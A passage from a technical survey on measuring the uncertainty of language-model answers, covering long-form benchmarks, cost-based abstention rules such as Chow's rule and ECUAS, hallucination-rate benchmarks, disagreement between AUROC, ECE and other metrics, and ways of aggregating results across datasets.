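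This is strong evidence about long reasoning with a short conclusion, but weak evidence about long answers that are partly right. A response with a faulty derivation and a correct result counts as fully correct. The format also makes agreement easy to measure, because most responses end in a verdict of correct or incorrect. Müller and colleagues note that recognising equivalent answers is much harder in open-ended text. Baseline accuracy on the multiple-choice prompts is also high, since a model that rejected every option would be right three times out of four.

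### Long answers with deterministic ground truth

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) label every part of a long answer without a judge. Their benchmark, SALT, generates tasks with exactly one correct output. The main results cover six tasks: two kinds of matrix product, predicting a program's output, logical deduction, translating a DNA sequence into its complement, and listing all words of a given kind in a passage. The 1,748 problems contain 54,797 "atoms", the smallest meaningful units, such as one number in a matrix. A "line" is a larger unit, such as a row of that matrix.

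An atom is correct only if it exactly matches the reference at the same position. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and weighted each task equally when averaging the results. They computed AUROC over all units together, which they call macro-AUROC, and within single answers, which they call micro-AUROC.

Confidence scores were significantly better at ranking lines than at ranking atoms. Within single answers, the AUROC for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, so the models' confidence was often little better than chance at locating an error. The size of the unit affected calibration less than ranking. The best score also depended on the metric. The sum of the token log-probabilities (the logarithm of the sequence probability) ranked units best, while several other token-based scores were better calibrated. All of these token-based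 scores performed better than stated confidence.

The labels contain no judging errors, but matching by position can count correct words as wrong. If the correct list is "red blue red green" and the model leaves out the first "red", all three remaining words count as errors. In the DNA task, one skipped letter shifts everything after it, and because there are only four letters, later ones then match the reference largely by luck. No confidence score could predict such matches. This probably lowers the AUROC for atoms, and it may be one reason why models got only 38% of the DNA atoms right on average, although the task needs just a fixed substitution. Amit and colleagues tried aligning the sequences first and found that this affected some tasks, but they regard matching by position as more realistic. That is true for a program that reads values by position, but aligned labels would be fairer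 for a person reading a list of colours.

Errors also tend to follow errors. When 15% of the earlier atoms in an answer were wrong, the next atom was right only about half the time. Shifted positions can't fully explain this. Amit and colleagues also replaced individual DNA letters in the model's partial answer, without changing its length, and found that wrong letters made the next letter less likely to be right. Thousands of atoms from a few hundred answers therefore carry much less information than thousands of independent atoms would.

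Reasoning improved the answers but made their errors harder to detect. Compared with otherwise identical models or prompts without reasoning, precision (the share of generated units that were correct) rose by 78% and ECE improved by 61%, but AUROC fell by 23%, in relative terms. The higher precision explained the gain in calibration. AUROC may have fallen partly because reasoning eliminated the mistakes that were easiest to detect. The study also measured confidence only on the final answer, which may also have contributed to the drop, because a model that has worked out a wrong number in its reasoning may copy it into the answer with a probability close to 1.

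## Scoring by the cost of errors and abstentions

Whether a system should give a doubtful answer depends on how much harm an error would do compared with giving no answer. Ranking metrics and calibration errors leave this comparison out. Metrics based on decision theory include it by assigning a cost to each outcome and adding up the costs to the user.

### Chow's rule

Chow's work on character recognition led to the basic rule. Suppose a correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs g. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and withholding it costs g. The system should therefore answer only when

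1 − p ≤ g

If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. It should always answer if the two penalties are equal.

The average cost over a test set combines coverage and selective risk:

cost = coverage × risk + g × (1 − coverage)

With score A and a threshold of 0.60, the system in the ten-answer example answers seven questions and gets one wrong. If g is 0.5, the cost is 0.10 for the error and 0.15 for the three abstentions, or 0.25 in total. Answering everything would cost 0.40, and answering nothing would cost 0.50.

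Some users also value a withheld answer differently depending on whether it was right. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive the threshold for this general case. Let a be the gain from giving a correct answer instead of withholding it, and b the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it. The system should answer when

p > b / (a + b)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two gains. In Chow's version, a is g and b is 1 − g, so the threshold is again 1 − g.

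The rule compares a cost with a probability, so it fails if the confidence values are wrong, even if they rank the answers well. If we halve every confidence in the ten-answer example, the highest becomes 0.475. With g at 0.5, the system answers nothing, and score A's cost doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

A developer can prevent this by converting the scores to calibrated probabilities, which work for any g, or by using labelled answers to find the threshold with the lowest cost. The second method works for any score, including semantic entropy, but the developer has to repeat the search whenever the costs change.

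### Utility at a chosen threshold

The same costs can be written as a utility, where higher is better. With t = 1 − g as the confidence required for an answer,

utility = ((1 − t) × correct − t × wrong) / N

where "correct" and "wrong" count only the answers given. Abstentions earn nothing. The utility equals g minus Chow's cost, so both put any two systems in the same order.

The table applies this to the ten-answer example. The columns headed "confidence ≥ t" follow the rule literally, while the last two use whichever threshold gives the highest utility on these ten answers.

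| t | Correct answers needed to offset one error | A, confidence ≥ t | B, confidence ≥ t | A, best threshold | B, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 |

Score A is better when an error cancels one correct answer, the two scores tie when it cancels three, and B is better when it cancels nine. A's most confident answer is wrong, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects every other answer. At t = 0.9, the best policy with score A is therefore never to answer. A developer who knows how many correct answers an error should cancel can choose between the scores without any other metric.

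Tuning the threshold triples both utilities at t = 0.75, because the raw confidences aren't calibrated at that point. Part of the gain is luck, since there are only ten answers.

Utility also shows whether a system is worth using at all. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* rewrites it as

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − t)

which is positive only if the accuracy of the answers given exceeds t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used this measure, with t at 0.65 and 0.85, to compare two ways of filtering the same answers from Qwen3-14B. One filter used the model's calibrated P(True). The other was a selector, an extra set of weights trained to predict whether an answer was correct.

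On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector again had a higher utility than the filter, but its utility was below zero, so never answering would have been better. Both methods had been calibrated only on TriviaQA. AUROCs could have shown the selector's lead on NQ-Open, but not that its utility was negative.

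### Averaging over all costs

Researchers often don't know what an error will cost the eventual user, so *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) averages Chow's cost over every possible value of g. The name stands for "expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems", which output an answer together with an uncertainty score.

For each g, the system gives an answer if 1 − c ≤ g, where c is its confidence, and the cost follows from whether the answer is correct. The metric then weights each cost by (n + 1)gⁿ⁻¹ and integrates over g from 0 to 1. Take an answer with confidence c. For g below 1 − c, the system abstains and pays g. For g above 1 − c, it answers and pays 1 if it is wrong. For open-ended questions, where the number of possible answers is very large, the two parts add up to

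(1 − c)ⁿ⁺¹ + ((n + 1)/n) × (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ) × wrong, for n > 0

(1 − c) − ln(1 − c) × wrong, for n = 0

where "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. ECUASₙ is the average over all answers, and lower is better. With few possible answers, as in multiple choice, the range of g is shorter, because even a guess has some chance of being right. Estienne and colleagues found that the formulas barely change once there are more than about 16 possibilities.

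The parameter n determines which users count most. At n = 0 the weight is 1/g, which emphasises users who mind an abstention much less than an error. At n = 1 all values of g have equal weight. At large n nearly all the weight goes to users who mind an abstention almost as much as an error, so confidence hardly matters and the metric approaches the ordinary error rate.

| n | Cost of a wrong answer at 0.99 | Cost of a correct answer at 0.50 | ECUASₙ of score A | ECUASₙ of score B |
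|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 0.50 | 0.764 | 0.710 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.25 | 0.558 | 0.608 |
| 128 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.403 | 0.403 |

Averaging over costs still requires choosing n, since B is better at n = 0 and A at n = 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

At n = 1, the penalty is (1 − c)² for a correct answer and 1 + c² for a wrong one, so ECUAS₁ is the Brier score plus the error rate. For score A this is 0.158 + 0.400 = 0.558, and for score B it is 0.208 + 0.400 = 0.608. ECUAS₁ also equals 1 minus twice the average utility over all values of t.

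When several uncertainty scores rate the same answers, the error rate is the same for all of them, so ECUAS₁ ranks them exactly as the Brier score does. The two rankings can differ only when the systems give different answers, because ECUAS₁ then penalizes a system for its mistakes as well as for its confidence in them.

Each ECUAS metric is a proper scoring rule, because for every g a system with the true probabilities makes the decisions with the lowest average penalty. Estienne and colleagues conclude from this that a user who counts errors needs the probability of the answer's meaning, not of its exact wording. They present this as a theoretical explanation for the earlier finding that grouping answers by meaning improves uncertainty scores.

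The argument also implies that entropy, even over meanings, isn't quite the right score for such a user. Suppose a model gives two meanings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on one question, and on another gives one meaning 0.65 and seven others 0.05 each. If those probabilities are accurate, its best answer to the second question is more likely to be correct, but the semantic entropy is about twice as high (1.33 compared with 0.67). Entropy is the optimal uncertainty score for a user whose loss function is log loss.

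Subramani and colleagues average over costs in another way. Their metric, EURO, compares confidence scores on the same answers and rescales the utility at each t, so that 0 means every decision was wrong and 1 means every decision was right:

EURO(t) = ((1 − t) × correct answers given + t × wrong answers withheld) / ((1 − t) × all correct + t × all wrong)

The area under this curve, AUC-EURO, summarises all values of t. It was designed to avoid favouring a constant confidence, as ECE does. If a model is right half the time, a score that gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one has an ECE of 0.25, while one that gives 0.5 to everything has an ECE of zero. AUC-EURO correctly ranks the first score higher, at 0.94 against 0.75. Because even an uninformative score gets 0.75, small differences in AUC-EURO can be important.

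Subramani and colleagues found the same conflict when they tested six models on tool calls. Two confidence estimators with a smoothed calibration error of 0.02 had an AUC-EURO of 0.78. An estimator that used the models' internal activations had a higher calibration error, 0.06, but also a higher AUC-EURO, 0.88. On summaries of scientific papers, though, every estimator, including the raw sequence probability, scored 0.92 when t was above two-thirds. This probably reflects low accuracy more than good confidence estimates, since withholding nearly everything is close to the best policy if most summaries count as wrong.

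### What ECUAS changes in practice

Estienne and colleagues first tested classifiers before and after recalibration. For one of them, VGG19 classifying photographs into 100 classes, recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.197 to 0.044, while AURC got slightly worse, from 0.082 to 0.092. ECUAS₀, divided by its value for a baseline that uses only the class frequencies, fell from 0.970 to 0.501. Before recalibration, VGG19 classified about three-quarters of the photographs correctly, but it was barely better than the baseline for a user who took its confidences literally and for whom errors were very harmful.

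They then tested seven language models on questions from TriviaQA. Automatic correctness labels had often been wrong in their preliminary experiments, so they removed ambiguous and outdated questions and kept 455. Every system's answer matched a reference exactly on 256 of these, and they labelled the answers to the other 199 by hand. The table gives results for two of the models.

| Model | Confidence | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | ECUAS₀ | ECUAS₁ |
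|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Sequence probability | 0.119 | 0.891 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | P(True) | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.853 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sequence probability | 0.044 | 0.729 | 0.032 | 0.278 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | P(True) | 0.044 | 0.700 | 0.036 | 0.368 | 0.098 |
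| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.780 | 0.010 | 0.185 | 0.073 |

The error rates for stated confidence differ because having the model give its answer and confidence in a single reply sometimes changed the answer. For Flash Lite, the three methods have nearly the same AURC, but ECUAS₀ is about twice as high for P(True) as for sequence probability. P(True) must have been very high on some wrong answers, which matters to anyone who reads it as a probability.

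Some of the AURC values in this study can't be right. For the stated confidence of another model, Ministral 3 8B, the reported AURC is 0.673 with an error rate of 23.1%. At that error rate, even the worst possible ranking, which puts every error first, would have an AURC of about 0.57. Tied confidences may be the cause. ECUAS doesn't have this problem because it averages a separate cost for each answer without sorting the answers.

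However, ECUAS₀ is very sensitive to wrong labels. Estienne and colleagues repeated the evaluation with automatic labels, using exact matching and then Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 7.3%, so about half the apparent errors were labelling mistakes. ECUAS₀ rose from 0.185 to 0.465, and sequence probability, at 0.329, now appeared to be the best method for this model. The best method by ECUAS₀ also changed for Ministral. A confident correct answer that is mislabelled as an error receives the same severe logarithmic penalty as a real confident error, so checking the most confident errors by hand is as important for ECUAS₀ as for AURC.

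### Raw values or recalibrated ones

Estienne and colleagues call it a major flaw that AURC ignores the probability values, and the VGG19 result supports their view. A user who sees "90%" will act on that number, and an evaluation that gives the same result for 90% and 50% can't show whether acting on it is safe.

The case for ranking metrics is that many useful scores, such as semantic entropy and sequence probability, were never meant as probabilities of being correct. ECUAS can't be applied to semantic entropy without converting it to a probability, and it penalises sequence probability for not matching the probability that an answer is correct. A developer can recalibrate either score on a few hundred labelled answers, but recalibration adds little if the ranking is poor. Estienne and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their metrics may not be appropriate for users who tune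 the rejection threshold on data and don't need interpretable scores.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrate both arguments. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy of 95.6% would have an ECUAS₁ of 0.086 and an ECUAS₀ of 0.181. Sequence probability and P(True) are both worse than that constant on both metrics, although their AUROCs of about 0.7 show that they contain information about errors. A user who treats the raw scores as probabilities of being correct would do better to ignore them, but discarding them would lose information that recalibration could make usable.

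Recalibration can also reverse a comparison. In the ten-answer example, score B has the better ECUAS₀. If we apply isotonic regression to both scores, as in the section on calibration, ECUAS₀ falls from 0.764 to 0.595 for A and from 0.710 to 0.608 for B, so A is now better. A's mistake at 0.95 now has a confidence of 0.857, which makes its penalty much smaller. Fitting and testing on the same ten answers exaggerates the gains, but the reversal shows that a raw ECUAS depends partly on the score's scale.

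As with ECE, the raw figure matters for a finished product that shows users confidence scores, but a comparison of scoring methods should first convert every score in the same way.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Many models are evaluated without any confidence score. The benchmark counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the model decides when to abstain. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero, guessing can only raise a model's score. With a penalty for wrong answers, guessing can also lower it.

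*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as correct ones, so each error cancels one correct answer. The score is the utility at t = 0.5 on a different scale, and a model maximises its expected score by answering whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

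The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

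The hallucination rate depends on where a model's threshold is set, so it doesn't measure how well the model ranks its answers. With score A, the system in the ten-answer example has a rate of 13% at a threshold of 0.85, 25% at 0.60 and 75% at 0.30, although its knowledge and ranking are the same at all three. However much a model knows, its rate is 0% if it refuses every question, and 100% if it never refuses and none of its answers is partly correct.

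In the published figures, different models lead on accuracy and net score. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

If the penalty for a wrong answer were only a third of the credit for a correct one, Fable 5.1 would lead by about 61 to 57. To find out which model is better at recognising its own errors, we would have to compare them at matched coverage, as with models trained to abstain, and that requires a confidence value for each answer.

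How often a model answers can change much faster than its knowledge. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% to 51%, while accuracy had risen only modestly. Those figures come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with the November ones. Most of the drop in hallucination rate probably came from declining questions the model would previously have guessed at. The model must also have improved in some other way, because a stricter threshold for answering would by itself have lowered accuracy slightly.

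Because of this dependence, the hallucination rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes both in the firm's overall index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Under these weights, a model that refuses all 3,000 questions gets the same score as one that answers all of them and gets half right. The net score is easier to interpret because its penalty for an error is explicit.

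### Stating the penalty in the question

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that benchmarks state the penalty in the question. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. In general, a threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t) points.

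If a benchmark states the target, it no longer penalises a model because its developer assumed a different cost of errors. Stating the target also allows a limited test of calibration without asking the model for a number. If the model follows the rule and its confidence is calibrated, more than 75% of the answers it gives at a target of 75% should be correct. Asking the same questions with several penalties gives several points of coverage and risk, which together provide some information about ranking. However, the points may not lie on a single curve, because the instructions can change the model's answers as well as whether it gives them.

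It isn't yet clear how well models can follow such targets. In the experiments with Qwen3-14B, the prompts stated the threshold, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model by the utility formula. Training used targets of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85. No variation in training produced a consistent gain, including one that compared rewards based on the stated target with a fixed penalty. Each training run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the approach. But the separate selector did improve decisions on TriviaQA, which suggests that the model's answers could be sorted better than the model sorted them itself.

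## Comparing methods across datasets, models and metrics

A paper on uncertainty methods usually reports several metrics for several models and datasets, and the best method often differs across these results. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) separates three choices behind each result. The target is what the score should predict, such as whether an answer is correct or whether the supplied documents support it. The criterion determines whether an answer meets the target, and the metric measures how well the score predicts that outcome. Most papers use correctness as the target but often leave the criterion implicit, so readers end up comparing results based on different definitions of a correct answer. Changing the criterion can reorder methods, as happens when a judge model replaces ROUGE-L. Changing the metric can also reorder them, even when the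 target and criterion stay the same.

### Which metrics can disagree

Some metrics can't disagree, because one is a rescaled version of the other.

| Relation | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Same number in another form | AURC and AUARC; normalised AURC and full-range PRR; Chow's cost and utility |
| Same order of methods if all of them score the same answers | AUROC, AUGRC and the PRR based on accepted errors; AURC, excess AURC and the PRR based on selective risk; Brier score, Brier skill score and ECUAS₁ |
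| Possibly different orders, even on the same answers | AUROC, AURC, ECE, Brier score and log loss |

Reporting both AUROC and AUGRC for ten methods on the same set of answers provides only one piece of evidence about how the methods rank.

For the last row, only experiments can show how often the metrics disagree. Metrics that depend only on the order of the answers mostly agree. On the SALT tasks, Amit and colleagues found that PRR was almost perfectly correlated with AUROC, so they dropped PRR from their main analysis. But a correlation over more than 50 models mostly reflects the large differences between them, so it doesn't rule out reversals like those Kang and colleagues found between two methods 0.01 apart.

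*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods of scoring uncertainty when language models grade students' work. The 14 questions covered essays, science, chemistry and mathematics teaching, and each had 60 to 150 student answers. Fourteen models graded every answer five times under each of three prompting strategies. Some methods measured how much the five grades differed, and others how much the written reasons differed. Li and colleagues ranked the methods for each combination of question, model and prompt, then averaged the ranks.

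Two of the four metrics, AUROC and AUARC, treat a grade as right or wrong. The C index and an error-rejection curve also account for how far off the grade is.

| Method | AUROC | C index | AUARC | Error-rejection area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the grades | 4.71 | 5.44 | 4.91 | 5.50 |
| Share of the most common grade | 4.82 | 5.50 | 5.01 | 5.51 |
| Gap between the two most common grades | 5.20 | 5.67 | 5.24 | 5.61 |
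| Number of different grades | 5.86 | 6.55 | 5.75 | 6.32 |
| Average word overlap between the reasons | 6.97 | 6.69 | 7.03 | 6.78 |
| Semantic entropy of the reasons | 9.95 | 9.70 | 9.18 | 9.08 |

These six methods come in the same order on all four metrics. Entropy's average rank of 4.71 is better than the 7.5 expected of a method chosen at random, but it means that three or four other methods typically did better. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that entropy "consistently attains the top rank".

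The first two methods, entropy and the share of the most common grade, are also nearly the same. Five grades can form only seven patterns of agreement, from all five alike to all five different, and the two methods never rank any two of these patterns in opposite orders. They differ only because the share gives the same value to some patterns that entropy separates, so the gap between them depends partly on how the software treats ties.

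### Calibration against ranking

Agreement between ranking metrics and ECE is much weaker. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. They computed three confidence scores for each model: length-normalised probability, stated confidence, and a separate model's (Llama 4 Maverick's) rating of how much the response hedged, with words such as "probably" or "might". They measured calibration by ECE with ten bins and ranking by AUROC.

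Kendall's coefficient between ECE and AUROC was low for all three scores and nearly zero for hedging, so knowing which model's hedging was best calibrated would be little help in finding the model whose hedging best separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of a model's uncertainty estimates. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but had poor uncertainty estimates, while a Qwen3 model about 15 points less accurate had some of the best.

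ECE and AUROC ordered the models differently, but hedging was the best of the three scores on both metrics, ahead of the second-best by about 10% when averaged over all 80 models. So the near-zero correlation doesn't mean that the best method for a given model will usually depend on which of the two metrics is used.

Small models got high AUROCs for hedging although their wording carried little information about their knowledge. They often did not follow the instructions or expressed no uncertainty, and the judge tended to rate such responses as very uncertain. Many of those responses were wrong, which produced the high AUROCs. Tao and colleagues checked the judge only in a small experiment. They also left out responses in the wrong format, which could affect weak models more than strong ones.

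Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar split on medical questions. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties, asked for a written answer that ended in one option, and computed semantic entropy from the options chosen in ten samples. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AUROC, significantly above the second-best in a bootstrap test (p = 0.03), but was among the worst calibrated. It answered only about half the questions in the common specialties correctly, so part of its lead may come from making many easily detected errors.

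They also compared scores for two reasoning models. One score came from a regression on three features of the reasoning: its length, the number of self-posed questions, and the number of times "Wait" appears. The table gives the results on common specialties.

| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.088 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Regression on the reasoning | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
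| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Sequence probability | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| s1.1-32B | Semantic entropy | 0.861 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| s1.1-32B | Regression on the reasoning | 0.769 | 0.039 | 0.116 |
| s1.1-32B | Sequence probability | 0.773 | 0.128 | 0.140 |

For both models, semantic entropy is best on AUROC and the Brier score, and the regression is best on ECE. The regression was trained on correctness labels for 40% of the questions, while semantic entropy used no labels. Fitting semantic entropy to the same labels would probably have lowered its ECE too, so the regression's lead on ECE is weak evidence that its three features are better.

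### Confidence when the wording or meaning changes

A score can do well on both calibration and ranking without looking at the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A score equal to the chance of answering the question correctly, and so identical for all ten answers, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Xia and colleagues therefore propose three further measures, none of which requires correctness labels:

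robustness = 1 − average SD of confidence over different wordings of the prompt

stability = 1 − average SD of confidence over answers with the same meaning

sensitivity = average of | D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest) |

SD is the standard deviation. The robustness measure uses ten wordings of the instruction, excluding any that don't produce an equivalent answer. For the other two measures, the model samples ten answers to one prompt and a judge groups them by meaning. D is the average absolute difference in confidence between answers from two groups, and "largest" and "smallest" refer to group size.

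Suppose a model answers "Canberra" eight times with a confidence of 0.9 and "Sydney" twice with 0.6. Stability on this question is 1 and sensitivity is 0.3. If all ten answers had a confidence of 0.9, stability would still be 1 but sensitivity would be 0.

Sensitivity doesn't depend on the direction of the change. It would still be 0.3 if "Sydney" had the 0.9 and "Canberra" the 0.6. In the simulation, a score that returned 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the difficulty of the question, had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as sequence probability on real data. Only stability distinguished the two, at 0.72 for the random score and at least 0.92 for sequence probability. High sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a score is good unless its stability is also high.

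The experiments covered ten confidence scores, eleven models and four sets of factual questions, with 1,000 test questions from each set. They left out scores based on agreement between samples. Nearly all the scores were robust and stable, but few were sensitive. P(True) was among the most sensitive. Its sensitivity was 0.23 when the two groups of answers were both right or both wrong, and 0.35 when only one group was right. The sensitivity of sequence probability rose only from 0.18 to 0.20, so most of the changes in that score had little to do with correctness.

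Xia and colleagues then computed Kendall's coefficient between every two metrics, over all models and scores, and averaged it over the four datasets.

| Metrics | Kendall's coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECE and Brier score | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| ECE and AUROC | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Brier score and AUROC | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| AUROC and sensitivity | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| AUROC and robustness | −0.33 | −0.39 to −0.27 |
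| Robustness and stability | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Stability and sensitivity | −0.80 | −0.82 to −0.76 |

The correlation of 0.30 between ECE and AUROC probably indicates mild disagreement, because lower is better for ECE, higher is better for AUROC, and the coefficients appear to use the raw values. In the published averages for SciQ, a set of science questions, 37 pairs of scores have no tie on either metric. In 31 of those pairs, the score with the higher AUROC also has the higher (worse) ECE.

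The best scores on each dataset show the same conflict:

| Metric | SciQ | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Attention score, 0.02 | Attention and hidden scores, 0.05 | Attention score, 0.04 | Hidden score, 0.02 |
| AUROC | SAPLMA, 0.75 | SAPLMA, 0.88 | SAPLMA, 0.75 | Boosted probability, 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | SAPLMA, 0.21 | P(True), 0.25 | P(True), 0.20 | P(True), 0.28 |

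SAPLMA is a probe on the model's internal state at the end of the answer, and boosted probability is a variant of token probability. The attention and hidden scores summarise the model's attention patterns and hidden states. These two scores had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61, so they ranked answers only slightly better than chance and behaved much like a constant close to the model's accuracy.

Combining the metrics did not make the choice easier. Xia and colleagues averaged each score's reciprocal rank (1 for first place, ½ for second, and so on) over all six metrics, and P(IK), a probe that uses only the question, came first. P(IK) gives every answer to a question the same confidence, which guarantees perfect stability and zero sensitivity. It therefore can't be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Its first place overall depends on which metrics were included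 in the average.

### Means, ranks and Elo ratings

Researchers also have to combine results over datasets and models. The simplest summary is the mean of the metric, and another is the average rank. Suppose two methods, X and Y, have these AUROCs on five datasets:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.708 | 1.2 |
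| Y | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.740 | 1.8 |

Y has the better mean because it is far ahead on the fifth dataset, and X has the better average rank because it is slightly ahead on the other four. A developer who doesn't know what questions users will ask should probably prefer Y, which is only slightly worse on four datasets and avoids a bad failure on the fifth. But if the fifth dataset has bad labels or only a few wrong answers, the large gap there may be noise, and using average rank limits its effect on the comparison.

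Average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose we add four variants of a third method, all worse than X and Y on the first four datasets but between them on the fifth. X then comes sixth on the fifth dataset. Its average rank becomes 2.0 while Y's remains 1.8, so Y is now ahead even though neither method's results have changed. This can happen in practice because benchmarks often include several close variants of one method.

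Ielanskyi and colleagues propose Elo ratings, which come from chess. They treat each combination of model and dataset as a game between two methods, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. Every method starts at 1,000. Before a game, the expected result for method X against method Y is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X)/400))

where R_X and R_Y are their ratings. Afterwards X's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Ielanskyi and colleagues set K to 2, drew games at random 100,000 times and averaged the ratings over the last 1,000 steps. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. In the example above, X wins four games out of five, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points.

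When methods were rated separately on question answering, code, constrained text and other groups of tests, none was best in every group. Simple methods were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. On code, where outputs are longer, sequence probability and EigenScore both did well. EigenScore measures the spread of the sampled answers in the model's internal representations. P(True) didn't stand out on any task.

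Length normalisation hurt performance in almost every setting except a test of whether uncertainty rises when the words of a passage are shuffled. In that test, answer length was a very strong score. A random score, included as a control, was rated highly among models without instruction tuning, which shows that the real methods did badly on those models. This would not have been clear without the control, because the ratings only compare methods with one another.

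Elo ignores the size of each win and the uncertainty in each AUROC. A win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2, so X's 241-point lead would be the same if it had lost the fifth dataset by 0.01. Playing 100,000 games stabilizes the ratings, but the games are repeated draws from a small set of results. The code ratings come from five models and the constrained-text ratings from nine, with one dataset for each task. More draws would not show whether the order holds on a second set of programming problems.

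Elo's main advantage over average rank is that it can combine studies that tested different but overlapping sets of methods. When every test includes every method and all pairs are compared equally often, the two give practically the same order, because both depend on the share of comparisons a method wins. A method's average rank is one plus the average number of methods that beat it, and its Elo rating settles where its expected wins match its actual wins.

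### How many independent results there are

Paired tests assess whether one method's lead over another could be due to chance, which none of these summaries shows. They use the difference between the two methods' results in each setting. The sign test counts how often each method wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. It ranks them by absolute value, then compares the rank total of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. Both tests assume that the pairs are independent.

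Results in large benchmarks are seldom independent. The design of Li and colleagues gives 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 paired results for any two methods. If these were independent, a method would need to win only 54% of them for a sign test to be significant at the 5% level. But the 42 results for each grading question all use answers to that question, so a feature that suits one method, such as a vague rubric, affects all 42. Similarly, the 42 results for each model all reflect that model's tendencies.

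The standard error of the average difference has to reflect this. With D datasets and M models, and P prompts for each combination, it is roughly

SE² = σ_D²/D + σ_M²/M + σ_R²/(DMP)

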